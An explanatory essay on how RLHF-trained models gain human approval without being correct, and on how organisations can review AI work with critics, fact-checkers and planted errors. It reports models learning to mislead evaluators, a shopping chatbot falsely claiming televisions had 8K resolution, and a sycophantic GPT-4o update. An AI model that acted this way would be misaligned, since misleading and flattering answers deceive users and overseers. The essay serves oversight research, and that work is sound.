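Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the experiment and found that the reading model could rarely have learned to answer correctly. The program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens during training, which they estimate left 86–88% of the questions without the information needed to answer them. The reward models were never given the passage, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right.

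When the critics reran the training with the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, almost every time. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and showed the whole passage to both it and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they used the new model but cut the passage as before, accuracy stayed close to guessing, which indicates that access to the whole passage accounted for most of the gain.

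Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, since real raters often can't read everything either. But they don't mention this in their article, and Chandna and colleagues reasonably object that a developer would try to avoid such a handicap.

The critics reran only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the human study. Their results don't change the finding that evaluators who had the passage approved more wrong answers from the trained model, but they do undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF would produce such a model. The original experiment is better evidence about a narrower case, in which neither the model nor the raters can find the right answer, so training can reward only persuasiveness. That case matches the second row of the table in the example above, while the corrected run resembles the third.

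The programming result is also open to doubt. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight length limit may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read. Nobody has rerun that part with these faults corrected.

This can happen without the model intending to mislead anyone, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well. The result depends on the reviewers' time, skill and tools, though the experiment didn't vary these. For example, a student with the full set of official tests would have caught every wrong program, because the researchers defined a wrong program as one that failed those tests.

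### Satisfaction and results in later studies

Researchers have since found the same gap between approval and results in other settings. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers who, unlike the chatbots, couldn't see every product's features. Another language model played the shopper and rated the advice. As training went on, ratings rose while the shoppers' true benefit fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot claimed two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer wanted, when neither did.

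The researchers then let the simulated shoppers see how a purchase had turned out before rating the advice, and ratings and true benefit now rose together. In a separate study with human participants, people who used chatbots trained this way also got better results and were more satisfied. Because a model produced the ratings used in training, the experiment supports the mechanism but can't show how large the effect would be with human raters.

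*Machine Bullshit* (2025) directly measured four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements that leave a false impression. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, but all four kinds became more common in a shopping test.

A commercial example followed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, which probably weakened the main signal that had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they hadn't been asked to test for flattery,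 and OpenAI released the update anyway. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

This case is more about flattery than factual error, and the update included several changes. Still, it shows that a large developer can mistake approval for improvement. It also supports the earlier advice to investigate an expert's unease even when nobody can identify its cause.

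### AI critiques of AI work

Another model might point out errors that reviewers lack the time or knowledge to catch. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then rated critiques of it. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it or merely sounded expert. OpenAI used these ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

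CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than contractors working alone, although the contractors typically had five years of Python experience and spent around 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems. Contractors who edited a CriticGPT critique produced more complete critiques than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

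The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique and lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and the critique may have swayed the second rater. Even the 6% means that one rater's careful review isn't enough to establish that an answer is flawless.

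Newer AI critics still make false claims. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 92.3% of the points made by each paper's best-rated human reviewer to be correct, compared with 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers' points were more significant on average, so an editor has good reason to read them. But about one in six was wrong, and an editor who passes them on unchecked will ask authors to correct faults that don't exist.

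### When help makes reviewers accept errors

People who receive AI advice may stop checking for themselves. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) measured this in fact-checking. Online workers with web access judged whether sentences from Gemini models' answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same 1,918 sentences and was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual worker.

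The fact-checker was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. It was right on 60.5% of them, while workers' majority votes were right on 71.3%. Using the majority votes for those sentences and the fact-checker for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different groups of workers different parts of the fact-checker's output for these difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations helped the workers when the fact-checker's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

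| Fact-checker's verdict | Workers' errors without help | Workers' errors with search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28.7% | 20.7% |
| Wrong | 38.5% | 36.0% |

Workers who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict erred only 14–16% of the time when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than workers with no help. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so the fullest help brought no clear overall improvement. Warnings that the verdict might be wrong didn't prevent this.

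The combined system reached 91.3% accuracy when it used a majority vote and the workers saw quotations. But in a later round, practised workers were right 82.7% of the time on the full set without help. Quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together lowered it. An organisation that adopts such a tool should test it again as its reviewers gain experience.

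*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people reporting illegal online content, points the same way. When the AI suggested the wrong legal provision, the odds that people chose the right one were about 11 times as high with "evaluative" help as with a conventional explanation of the AI's answer. The range of uncertainty is wide, from about 4 to 28 times. In this field, evaluative help usually means evidence for and against the options instead of a recommendation. People were misled most when the suggested provision was close to the right one.

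Advice can also make reviewers agree for the wrong reason. In a small example from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), a paper's original reviewers scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8, while four people who read the same AI critique of it scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. One example can't establish a pattern, but if the critique made the scores more similar, the four verdicts were no longer independent. Asking the AI to check its own critique didn't help, since it scored the critique 8 and found no faults in it.

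### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can measure how many errors reviewers miss by putting known errors into some of the work and counting how many they report. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) did this in *EduPanel* with an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve experts first scored 12 videos by themselves. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which gave 26 usable planted errors.

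If we pair a planted error with a sound score, the experts agreed less with the error about 77% of the time. By the usual formulas, that is a d′ of about 1.0, somewhat below the radiologists' 1.3 for X-rays. The experts could tell bad advice from good, but far from reliably, even though the errors were large and the experts had already formed their own opinions and been told that the AI could be wrong.

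Seeing the AI's unaltered scores seemed to help the experts, whose average distance from the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Part of this improvement may be circular, because the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments.

A planted-error test also needs items without errors, to measure false alarms, and enough planted errors to estimate the hit rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 24 of 40 errors has a measured hit rate of 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them before the work goes out.

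The result also gives an estimate of how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and found 30 real ones in those documents, the documents probably contained about 50, of which 20 remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs were harder for people to catch than natural bugs, but a rater had already spotted those natural bugs, and training on approval tends to leave errors that people miss. The best errors to plant are therefore real ones that earlier reviewers missed and a deeper check later found.

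### Organising the review

Where a test of behaviour exists, it should come before anyone's opinion. The tests should go beyond the two or three that a busy reviewer would think of, because a system trained on approval is most likely to pass those. For a billing program, someone could prepare 50 difficult invoices in advance, with the correct totals, and keep them where the AI system can't access them.

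Much work has no such test, so reviewers have to judge it by reading. They should write down what would make it acceptable before they open it, so that fluent prose doesn't change their standard. For *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts judged 280 AI-produced pieces of social science research on fixed criteria, such as whether the method could support the conclusion. They didn't know which version of the system had produced each piece. Their agreement averaged 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study had no comparison group without fixed criteria, so the agreement may not be due to them. A fixed list can also omit the fault that matters, as OpenAI's did, so reviewers need a place to record other concerns.

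Reviewers who use an AI critique should record their own verdict first. They can then check the evidence for each point in the critique, as they would for any other claim. For fact-checking, a tool that shows only quotations and links is safer than one that also gives a verdict.

The organisation should send some of the work that reviewers approve to an expert who has plenty of time, full access to the sources and no knowledge of the first verdict. Suppose quick reviewers approve 800 of 1,000 reports, and an expert examines 100 of the 800 at random and finds serious errors in 12. About 12% of the approved reports then probably contain serious errors, with a plausible range of 7% to 20%. If the organisation changes models and approval rises to 90%, it should repeat the expert check before concluding that the new model is better. When the results of advice soon become clear, such as whether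 a customer kept a recommended television, it can also ask for ratings at that point instead of straight after the advice.
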